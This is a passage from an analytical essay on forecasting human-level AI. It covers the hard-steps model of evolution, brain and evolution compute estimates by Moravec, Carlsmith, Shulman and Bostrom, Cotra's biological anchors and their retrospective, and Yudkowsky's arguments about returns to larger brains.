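Hard steps tend to spread out over billions of years, so two of them are unlikely to fall close together. The human and chimpanzee lines split about 6 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the emergence of human intelligence, then in the model the other six are equally likely to fall anywhere in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6 / 4,400, or 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer with high confidence that at most one hard step separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

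Shulman extends the claim to all of primate history, which began 55 to 85 million years ago. The same calculation gives a 7–11% chance of a second hard step in that time, so the claim is less secure for this longer period.

This limits how much luck evolution could have needed to get from an ape's brain to a human's, but it does not rule out one extremely improbable event. Carter himself suggested that "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" was a hard step. Mills and colleagues list eight works that propose hard steps, and all eight include the origin of *Homo sapiens* or something close to it.

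Language is one candidate for that event. People can combine words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, without any fixed limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that this ability might have required a specific combination of genetic changes, each useless alone. Natural selection would not have favoured the changes individually, so the chance that all of them spread could have been tiny. Other researchers think language developed gradually, much as eyes did, because each improvement was useful. If they are right, language did not require a hard step.

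### The dispute over whether intelligent life is rare

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to put Carter's argument on a firmer statistical basis. They chose four transitions in advance: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells), sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. They then used the date of each transition to estimate how long it typically takes. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, which would make intelligent life exceptionally rare.

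They started by assuming that they did not know even roughly how long each transition typically takes. Their prior gave a typical time between 1 and 10 billion years the same probability as one between 10 and 100 billion, and so on for every further factor of ten. Earth's history is evidence against very short times, because two of the four transitions, to complex cells and to intelligence, each took over a billion years. It can't provide the same kind of evidence against very long times, because anyone who exists to date the transitions will find that they all happened in time, however improbable they were. The probability of the observed dates therefore never falls to zero, however long the typical times are.

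The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far the prior extends. A prior that allows typical times of up to 10²⁰ years covers ten factors of ten above 10 billion years, while one that allows up to 10¹⁰⁰ years covers 90. The dates barely distinguish among these long times, so raising the limit makes intelligence look rarer without any new evidence. The paper acknowledges that choosing limits introduces an assumption.

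They argue that evolution could take a very long time because it might have to search a huge number of combinations. A random search for one particular combination of 100 yes-or-no features has to cover about 10³⁰ possibilities. But a large search space does not always make a problem hard. As they note, a protein with 300 units has over 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, yet most proteins fold into the right one within seconds because the forces between the units guide them there. Evolution had selected those proteins to fold reliably, and no such selection could have happened before life began. The argument is therefore strongest for the origin of life, which engineers don't have to repeat.

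Mills and colleagues reject Carter's assumption that conditions on Earth did not delay human evolution. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so a species like ours could not have lived during the first 91% of Earth's history. Fires may need even more oxygen than people do, and a civilisation without fire could not smelt metal or burn fuel in engines. On this view, humans evolved late because Earth became suitable for them late, and the evolution of intelligence need not be improbable.

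They also question whether the proposed hard steps were unique. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The ancestors of plants became able to photosynthesise more than a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But a small amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know about them. The first lineage to succeed may also occupy the available habitats and prevent others from following.

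Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they acknowledge that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts. Their explanation is also incomplete. Oxygen had reached suitable levels by 400 million years ago, so a lack of oxygen cannot explain why no technological species appeared between then and the arrival of humans.

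The formula for hard steps also applies to this shorter period. Suppose that a species like ours became possible 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another 1.1 billion. If one hard step was still to come, 27% of successful planets would have completed it as early as we did. With two hard steps the figure falls to 7%, and with three to 2%. Even if oxygen explains most of the delay, the dates are consistent with one hard step on the way to humans. They are also consistent with none, if evolution normally takes a few hundred million years to get from early land animals to people.

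Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment caused long delays but keeps the model. The ability to make oxygen by photosynthesis, for example, evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. If Δ is the total time during which the next step was impossible, the last of n hard steps happens on average at

(n·T + Δ) / (n + 1)

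Watson takes T to be about 5.7 billion years, with humans appearing 80% of the way through. The best fit is four hard steps if there are no delays, and between two and three if delays add up to 1.5 billion years. His preferred candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

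Astronomers may be able to test these views by studying the atmospheres of distant planets. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, they should almost never find oxygen made by living things, but if Mills and colleagues are right, it should be common on old, Earth-like planets.

Most of this dispute matters less for AI than for the search for aliens, because computers already exist and engineers can ignore how hard it was to evolve cells or photosynthesis. They need to know whether the emergence of human intelligence was a hard step, which they cannot tell from the dates. As some evidence that it wasn't, Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. But differences of degree can be hard to produce, and no other animal has developed science.

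### Hard for evolution and hard for engineers

Even if human intelligence was easy to evolve, the argument still needs premise 3 to link what evolution can do to what engineers can do. Shulman argues that evolution sets an upper limit on how hard intelligence is to engineer. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, but it searches blindly among small changes to existing organisms. People have less time and fewer resources, but they have theories and can plan. They have learned to use fire, fly faster than sound and split atoms for energy, none of which was easy for evolution. If intelligent search is much faster than blind search, a problem that evolution solved should be well within engineers' reach.

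However, the limit holds only if engineers' methods are good enough to make up for having far fewer resources than evolution. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to test designs on, and some problems may be manageable only with resources on that scale. For example, bacteria can survive and reproduce in the wild, but engineers have never built a robot that can.

There are good reasons to expect better methods of producing intelligence than evolution's, because evolution selected for reproductive success rather than for intelligence itself. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to brains, such as parasites' ability to infect hosts and immune systems' ability to resist them. Engineers can select for intelligence directly and power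 their machines with electricity.

They can also examine brains that already work, which gives them a chance even if premise 2 is false. Waiting for an event that happens on one planet in 10²⁰ is hopeless, but it may be possible to copy the result once it exists. Birds made it easier to believe that flight was possible, and aircraft designers did not have to repeat the evolution of feathers.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that confidence in engineers must rest on evidence from outside the evolutionary argument, such as engineers' record in AI research. Someone very confident in engineers would not need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. Someone with very little confidence would not be persuaded by learning that intelligence evolved easily. The argument is most useful to people who think engineers can solve moderately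 difficult problems but don't know whether intelligence is one of them.

How AI develops would also depend on where in evolution any hard step occurred. If the hard step was the basic design of early nervous systems, engineers could study that design in living animals. Shulman thinks AI might then go from the level of a mouse or chimpanzee to human level with little warning. If the hard step came after the split from chimpanzees, engineers might match the abilities of animals and then make little progress for a long time. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that the first kind of nervous system to evolve on a planet may often be one that cannot be extended to human level, and that it may prevent a better kind from evolving. Engineers could commit to a limited design in the same way, but they would find it easier to abandon it and start again.

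## Estimating the computing power needed from brains and from evolution

Copying evolution on a computer would take enormous computing power, while methods as good as the brain's might need only as much as a brain uses. Forecasters have estimated both amounts and used past trends in hardware to predict when somebody could afford them.

### From a hardware trend to a date

The waiting time depends on how far away the target is and how fast computing grows:

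years to wait = log(computation needed / computation affordable now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose human-level AI needs 1,000 times more computation than anyone can afford today. If the amount a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year and budgets stay fixed, the wait is 17 years. If developers also spend more and train for longer, so that the computation they use grows fivefold a year, the wait is just over four years. A tenfold error in the computation needed moves the date by 5.8 years in the slower case and 1.4 years in the faster one. Forecasters can get a usable date from a very rough estimate of the computation needed if they have the growth rate right.

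They also have to decide whether to count the computing needed to run a system or to train it. Running is measured as a rate, in FLOP/s, and training as a total, in FLOP. Training usually takes far more computing than a single use. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train it. The earliest forecasts considered only the computing needed to run a mind.

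### How much computing matches a brain

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, based his estimate on the retina, which he could compare with robot vision programs. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

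In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate in which he scaled up the same retina figure by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10¹³. He predicted from the falling cost of computers that a $10,000 machine would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he again expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

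He was right about the hardware. In 2020 an Nvidia V100 chip cost about $10,000 and ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). But nobody had software that could make a V100 think like a person.

Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. He asked how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. The minimum needed could be much lower, since the brain may not do tasks in the most efficient way.

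Carlsmith relied mainly on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If imitating a signal takes between one and about a hundred operations, the total falls roughly within the range he finds plausible, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

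Carlsmith gave less weight to scaling up from one part of the brain, as Moravec did with the retina, because the retina may not be typical of the rest. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also need much more computing than Moravec's vision programs. To set an upper limit, Carlsmith combined the brain's energy supply with Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. He also considered estimates based on the amount of communication inside the brain, but didn't check them closely.

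Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do a brain's work, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. An H100 runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so on his central estimate one chip is fast enough, though it does not necessarily have enough memory. The top of his plausible range is 10,000 times the bottom, a gap that price-performance would take 23 years to cover if it improved by 49% a year.

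### Replaying evolution in a year

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to find intelligence as evolution did, by simulating animals and selecting among them. They counted neurons because each simulated brain would have to develop, learn and act before its intelligence could be measured. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, the total would be 10²⁴, and they multiplied this by ten to include all other animals. Early humans add little to the count, since fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each had fewer than 10¹⁸ in total.

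They then imagined simulating these 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year. The computing power required depends on how much detail each neuron needs. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and the realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Modelling each neuron in many separate compartments would take another 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, while modelling groups of neurons together could reduce the simple model's requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

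| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to replay evolution in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons together, cheapest case | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments, dearest case | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Their inputs give the upper figure, but the lower one should be about 10³⁴. The 10³¹ figure would be right only if simulating a neuron took a thousandth of an operation per second. Subtracting three orders of magnitude twice, instead of once, for the least computationally demanding neuron model would produce exactly this error, but that is only a guess at what happened.

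The error matters for their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they assumed that computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century of that growth would multiply computing power by 10¹⁵, just reaching 10³¹ FLOP/s. Reaching the corrected figure would take about 120 years, which supports their conclusion better than their original figure did. Reaching the top of the range would take nearly 190 years.

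The rate in FLOP/s depends on the arbitrary choice to finish in one year. Taking ten years would cut the rate tenfold without changing the total, so the total in the last column is the figure to compare with other estimates and with the computation used to train real AI systems.

### Cotra's anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written when she was an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods.

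The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised it about a thousandfold because AI systems learn far more slowly than children. The language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had played the video game StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. She still doubted this anchor because, if it were right, companies could probably have already trained a transformative model for $30 million to $1 billion, and none had.

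For the three neural-network anchors, she assumed a model that does ten times as much computing as a brain, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable parameters. She calculated the cost of training it as

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs to process one second of human experience. H is the horizon length, the number of such seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. N is the number of examples the model needs, which rises with its number of parameters. If F is 10¹⁶, H is 30 seconds and the model needs roughly one example per parameter, the result is about 10³² FLOP. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but learning to run a business might take years per example. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and divided it into short, medium and long ranges, which together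 span one second to about 32 years.

The genome anchor has the same F and a long horizon, but only 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. It assumes that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra noticed that a mouse's genome is about as large as ours. If this anchor were right, somebody could have spent about $2 million to train a mouse-sized model that learns new video games as quickly as people do, but no one had managed it.

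Finally, the evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains since neurons appeared, about 600 million years (10¹⁶ seconds) ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP each second and 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

Epoch AI's summary of the framework gives these medians and weights:

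| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The evolution anchor is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹, but this is partly a coincidence. A nematode such as *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure amounts to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, whereas the low end assumes one. At Cotra's rate, Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count would give 10⁴³.

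### How the date followed

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount. She expected spending to increase rapidly until 2025. After that, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She also assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

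The median now looks late, mainly because effective computation (the amount used, adjusted for better algorithms) has grown faster than Cotra assumed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. She came fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later data show a threefold gain a year. She had based her figure on a single study of image classifiers and then lowered it, and she said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Faster progress in algorithms and longer training runs made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

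Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP. Reaching the medium-horizon anchor from there takes 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. The choice among anchors affected the date much less. According to the retrospective, keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the date, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

The retrospective also reports that Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives 2030 when run with the newer growth rates. This is a recalculated, unconfirmed prediction, and it still assumes that one of these anchors is about right.

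### Objections to counting evolution's computation

Two objections suggest that replaying evolution could take more than the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Many readers have treated the anchor as an upper bound, reasoning that evolution produced human intelligence with this much computation, so engineers should never need more.

The calculation includes only brains, but simulated animals also need an environment. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, raised this objection to Cotra's estimate, and Shulman and Bostrom had discussed it earlier. Using another 10²⁵ FLOP per second for the environment would only double the total. That would provide about 20 billion operations a second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, but only 10,000 for each of the 10²¹ worms, to simulate everything it touches, eats and meets. If each worm's surroundings needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s, the total would rise to about 10⁴⁸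 FLOP. Simulating the physics exactly would take far more. Evolving robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that doing so in real time might take millions of years.

They think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible, since programs have learned chess and Go in worlds that take very little computing power to simulate. But nobody knows how simple an environment could be and still produce general intelligence.

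The other objection is that evolution may have failed to produce intelligence on other planets, and the observation selection effect would keep us from seeing those failures. If evolution needed luck after neurons appeared, and a replay had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, engineers would need about a thousand attempts on average, or 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Luck before the first neurons doesn't matter, because the replay would start with neurons already in place.

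Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to derive an upper bound from energy instead. They describe converting the sunlight that reaches the Earth into FLOP, at the efficiency of either a human brain or a whole human body, and report bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These numbers are hard to reproduce. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, 600 million years of sunlight would power about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, more than a million times their higher bound. Their draft, which they call unpolished, therefore only weakly supports a limit below Cotra's.

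Other considerations make 10⁴¹ look far too high. Besides not selecting for intelligence, evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers could avoid such waste and give their simulated animals a series of steadily harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that the saving is unknown and could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The largest figure can't apply to their least demanding case, because it would cut the total to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and human-level intelligence would then evolve on a single H100 in half a minute. A saving of 10 orders of magnitude would leave 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

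Developers also search differently from evolution. Natural selection acts on random changes to a genome, and each animal provides little information beyond how many offspring it left. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters at once. It can get much more information from each example if the network gets a clear measure of error. Where feedback is rare and comes late, as in an animal's life, the advantage may be smaller.

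Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach for a related reason. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review of the debate, reports that he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He thought new methods would make the biological comparisons irrelevant, much as aircraft became possible within a few years once inventors had the right ideas. As of 2026, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, progress has come mostly from more computing and steadily better algorithms rather than the kind of break from existing methods he expected. But his doubts about the anchors don't depend on such a break, because a different search could need much more or much less computation than evolution used.

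### What real training runs have used

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, the largest estimate Epoch had published by September 2025. Extrapolating the fivefold yearly growth gives around 4 × 10²⁷ for the largest runs of late 2026.

By Cotra's unadjusted figure, Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. It took 200 trillion times less than the evolution anchor. Cotra's medians assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to count the improvement in algorithms since then. Threefold gains each year for five years multiply Grok 4's figure by about 240, to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. That is above her median for the lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of her median for a short horizon. No AI system has yet had an effect like the Industrial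 Revolution's. This counts slightly against the lifetime anchor, though Cotra's range for that anchor extended many factors of ten higher.

AI systems can already do many tasks that take people hours, and developing those abilities took far less computation than evolution's total. But developers train language models on text that people wrote, a product of human intelligence that evolution had to do without. The small amount of computation used in training therefore doesn't show that a search from scratch would take little computation, or that as little would be enough for abilities people rarely write down.

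Even if 10⁴¹ FLOP were certain to be enough for human-level AI, we could not use that figure to set a latest date for its arrival. At the H100's efficiency, that much computation would take 7 × 10²⁸ joules, or more than 100 million years of the world's current energy use. The 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues thought possible for today's kind of chip would reduce this to about 600,000 years. The project could become feasible this century only if better algorithms removed most of the computation, and developers would then no longer be replaying evolution.

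## What human evolution shows about the returns to better brains

The evolution anchor measures how much computation evolution used, but not whether intelligence got harder to improve along the way. Yudkowsky looks for evidence on this in the last few million years, when our ancestors' brains grew from the size of a chimpanzee's and became capable of science. He argues that the returns to better brains did not diminish sharply in that time, and that AI systems improving themselves should therefore also get large returns.

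### From the pace of evolution to the pace of AI

Because better brains did not make mutation and selection work faster, Yudkowsky treats natural selection as a roughly steady outside pressure and asks how much ability it produced. By his figures, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each gain had needed ten times as much selection as the last, the second interval would have been 32 million years.

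He thinks ability rose in proportion to cumulative selection, or slightly faster. Proportional growth means doubling cumulative selection doubles ability, so r is 1. If each equal gain took ten times as long as the last, ability would rise only with the logarithm of cumulative selection, as in his "intelligence fizzle".

Yudkowsky then supposes that minds improve themselves along the same curve. A mind too weak to match what selection achieved would stall, while a stronger one would improve faster as it became more capable. He expects few systems to fall between these outcomes.

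He himself raises the objection that nobody has shown that the two intervals contain similar amounts of improvement. He replies that the trends in throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes "just sort of look linear", or slightly faster than linear. He supports this impression with arguments based on the brain's energy budget, population genetics and the lack of any rival species.

### Why better-designed brains grew larger

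The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. The species could have a smaller brain and use the saved energy for its immune system, or it could use the more efficient design to think more. Selection should favour the smaller brain if extra thinking is worth little. But brains grew about fourfold, so Yudkowsky infers that extra thinking was still worth a lot.

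More efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting, because each dollar now buys more light. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox.

A simple model makes the condition exact. Let B be the size of the brain, e its efficiency and c the energy cost of each unit of brain. The brain does e·B units of cognitive work, and the benefit to reproduction is that amount raised to a power a between 0 and 1. Selection then favours the brain size that maximises

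(e·B)^a − c·B

The best brain size is proportional to e^(a/(1−a)). The table shows how much more efficient the brain must become before quadrupling its size is worthwhile.

| a | Benefit from doubling cognitive work | Efficiency gain needed | Increase in cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74% | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.2 | 15% | 256-fold | 1,024-fold |

If the benefit rises only with the logarithm of cognitive work, the best brain size is 1/c, however efficient the brain becomes. Within this model, better design can explain larger brains only if the benefit rises faster than logarithmically. Returns could still diminish steeply, as they do when a is 0.2.

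The argument also depends on brains being equally hard to feed throughout human evolution. Meat and cooking may have made energy easier to get. If they cut the effort of feeding a brain of a given size to a quarter, the best brain size would quadruple even with logarithmic returns and no improvement in design. The value of thinking may also have changed, for example because larger groups or better tools gave people more to think about. The growth of the brain is therefore much weaker evidence about returns than the household comparison suggests.

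Yudkowsky's more secure conclusion is that, contrary to what some sceptics claim, further gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more computing power. Humans evolved from *Australopithecus* without needing a brain a hundred times as large, even to run five million years of improvements in design, and John von Neumann did not need a brain twice the normal size.

Yudkowsky also accepts that growth eventually stopped. Childbirth limits the size of a baby's head, but some people have larger heads than others without harm to their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. He concludes that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains very recently. The average endocranial volume of *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 millilitres in the late Palaeolithic, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and brains have shrunk since. By the logic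 of the Jevons argument, the reproductive returns to larger brains may have levelled off, though perhaps only because people could rely more on one another's knowledge.

### How weak an improvement can be

Yudkowsky's argument from population genetics starts with a single mutation whose carriers have, on average, 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else. Most such mutations still die out, because the first few carriers may happen to have no children. The chance that one spreads to the whole population is about 2s.

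A mutation that survives this early stage multiplies by about 1 + s each generation. It takes about ln(N)/s generations to become common in a population of N individuals, and about as long again to replace the last of the old version. The total is

2·ln(N)/s generations

With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, a successful mutation takes 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or about 875 generations, to spread. The chance of success is 6%, so the mutation would have to occur about 17 times on average before it spread. Population size matters little, since even with 10,000 individuals it would take about 610 generations. The table keeps N at 500,000 and assumes 25 years per generation.

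| Advantage s | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 260 | 6,600 |
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 260,000 | 6.6 million |

A mutation with a 0.01% advantage would take longer to spread than the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. So the mutations that transformed the brain in that time must have had much larger advantages.

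Weak mutations also succeed less often. If M new helpful mutations appear in each generation and each raises fitness by s, about 2·M·s of them will eventually spread. Fitness therefore improves at a rate proportional to 2·M·s². If every mutation became ten times weaker, fitness would improve 100 times more slowly. Yudkowsky concludes that returns on single mutations cannot have fallen far, because evolution would then have nearly stopped.

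He uses this to answer the suggestion that human ancestors simply experienced far more selection for intelligence. He agrees that selection probably intensified, since people compete with their brains more than scorpions do. A 2007 study by Hawks and colleagues even claimed that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold after farming began, though much of that change may have affected digestion and skin colour. But each extra mutation could have spread only if it gave a real advantage. If there was a great deal of selection, he says, we should expect a correspondingly large mental gap between humans and chimpanzees.

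The formulas limit how weak successful mutations could have been, but they don't limit how rare those mutations were. Intelligence could still have become harder to improve because fewer mutations helped, even if each helped as much as before. A growing population could have hidden this by producing more mutations to select from, just as a growing workforce can hide the rising difficulty of improving chips.

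A small gain in ability can also produce a much larger advantage in reproduction. Under sexual selection, if everybody prefers the cleverest mate, someone who is only slightly cleverer may have many more children. Suppose a mutation makes its carriers 0.1% better at finding food but raises their total reproductive advantage to 3% because it also attracts mates. It will spread in 875 generations instead of 26,000. Yudkowsky accepts that this weakens his bound, because a machine working on a scientific problem gets no such extra reward for being slightly better. Competition for status could have the same effect, as could culture if a slightly better learner gains access to far more knowledge.

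### What the skulls show

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the fossil record more carefully than Yudkowsky could. It uses brain volumes for 285 skulls of extinct hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, and separates changes within each species from differences between species. It runs each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and family trees.

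Brains grew relative to body size over time within species, and they grew faster in species that lived later. Growth was slow in *Australopithecus africanus* and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues conclude that ordinary selection within populations can explain the whole increase. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, because his formulas describe mutations spreading through one population. A weakness of the study is that it lacked body weights for 184 of the skulls, so the researchers drew each missing weight at random from the range for similar specimens. Other ways of filling the gaps gave much the same results.

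Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) also found acceleration in an earlier analysis, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*. They measured how far hominin brains exceeded the size expected for a primate of the same weight. Their best model combined a trend towards larger brains with acceleration, and by their measure of fit it is about 18 times as likely as a trend without acceleration.

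But growth was much less smooth than "looks linear" suggests. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined data from 14 studies and found four phases. Brain size was fairly stable from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, was stable again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Brains therefore grew during only about 1.2 of the last 3.2 million years. The two periods of growth lasted 0.5 and 0.7 million years, so the second was far less than ten times as long as the first.

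The long pauses are hard to explain by the difficulty of design alone, because growth resumed afterwards without any sign that the problem had become easier. Gingerich's estimate of change from one generation to the next, 0.15 standard deviations, supports the same conclusion. Assuming a standard deviation in brain size of about 10% within a species, brains could have grown from 450 to 1,400 millilitres in about 75 generations, or less than 2,000 years, if every step at that rate had been upwards. The growth took millions of years, so most of the steps must have cancelled out.

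This supports Yudkowsky's view that size alone was not the main obstacle. If enlarging the *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, he argues, selection could have produced humans much sooner. But the slow growth could also mean that the disadvantages of larger brains usually outweighed the benefits. In that case, the dates reflect changes in diet, climate and social life more than the difficulty of improving intelligence.

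Brain volume is also a poor measure of ability. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that made sophisticated tools between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago with a brain of only about 430 millilitres. Brain size relative to body size is not reliable either. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that, of capuchin monkeys and gorillas, the one with the relatively larger brain has the lower cognitive ability.

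### Neurons, energy and toddlers

Counting neurons gives a better comparison of brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about as many as one would expect in an ordinary primate brain enlarged to human size. She estimates that a chimpanzee brain has about 28 billion. An elephant's brain is much larger than ours, but most of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

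These counts fit Yudkowsky's observation that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. He explains the likeness by how long evolution takes to make improvements that depend on one another. A mutation that is useful only in combination with another cannot spread until the other is common. If each such mutation takes 875 generations to spread, only about 270 could have followed one another since the split from chimpanzees. Many independent improvements could have spread at once, but evolution had little time to build a complicated new organ.

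Neuron counts don't show how much of the gain in human intelligence came from larger brains and how much from better wiring, because size and wiring changed together. If human brains are little more than enlarged chimpanzee brains, tripling the neurons must have produced very large returns. If most of the gain came from better wiring, as Yudkowsky believes, the returns to size may have been small.

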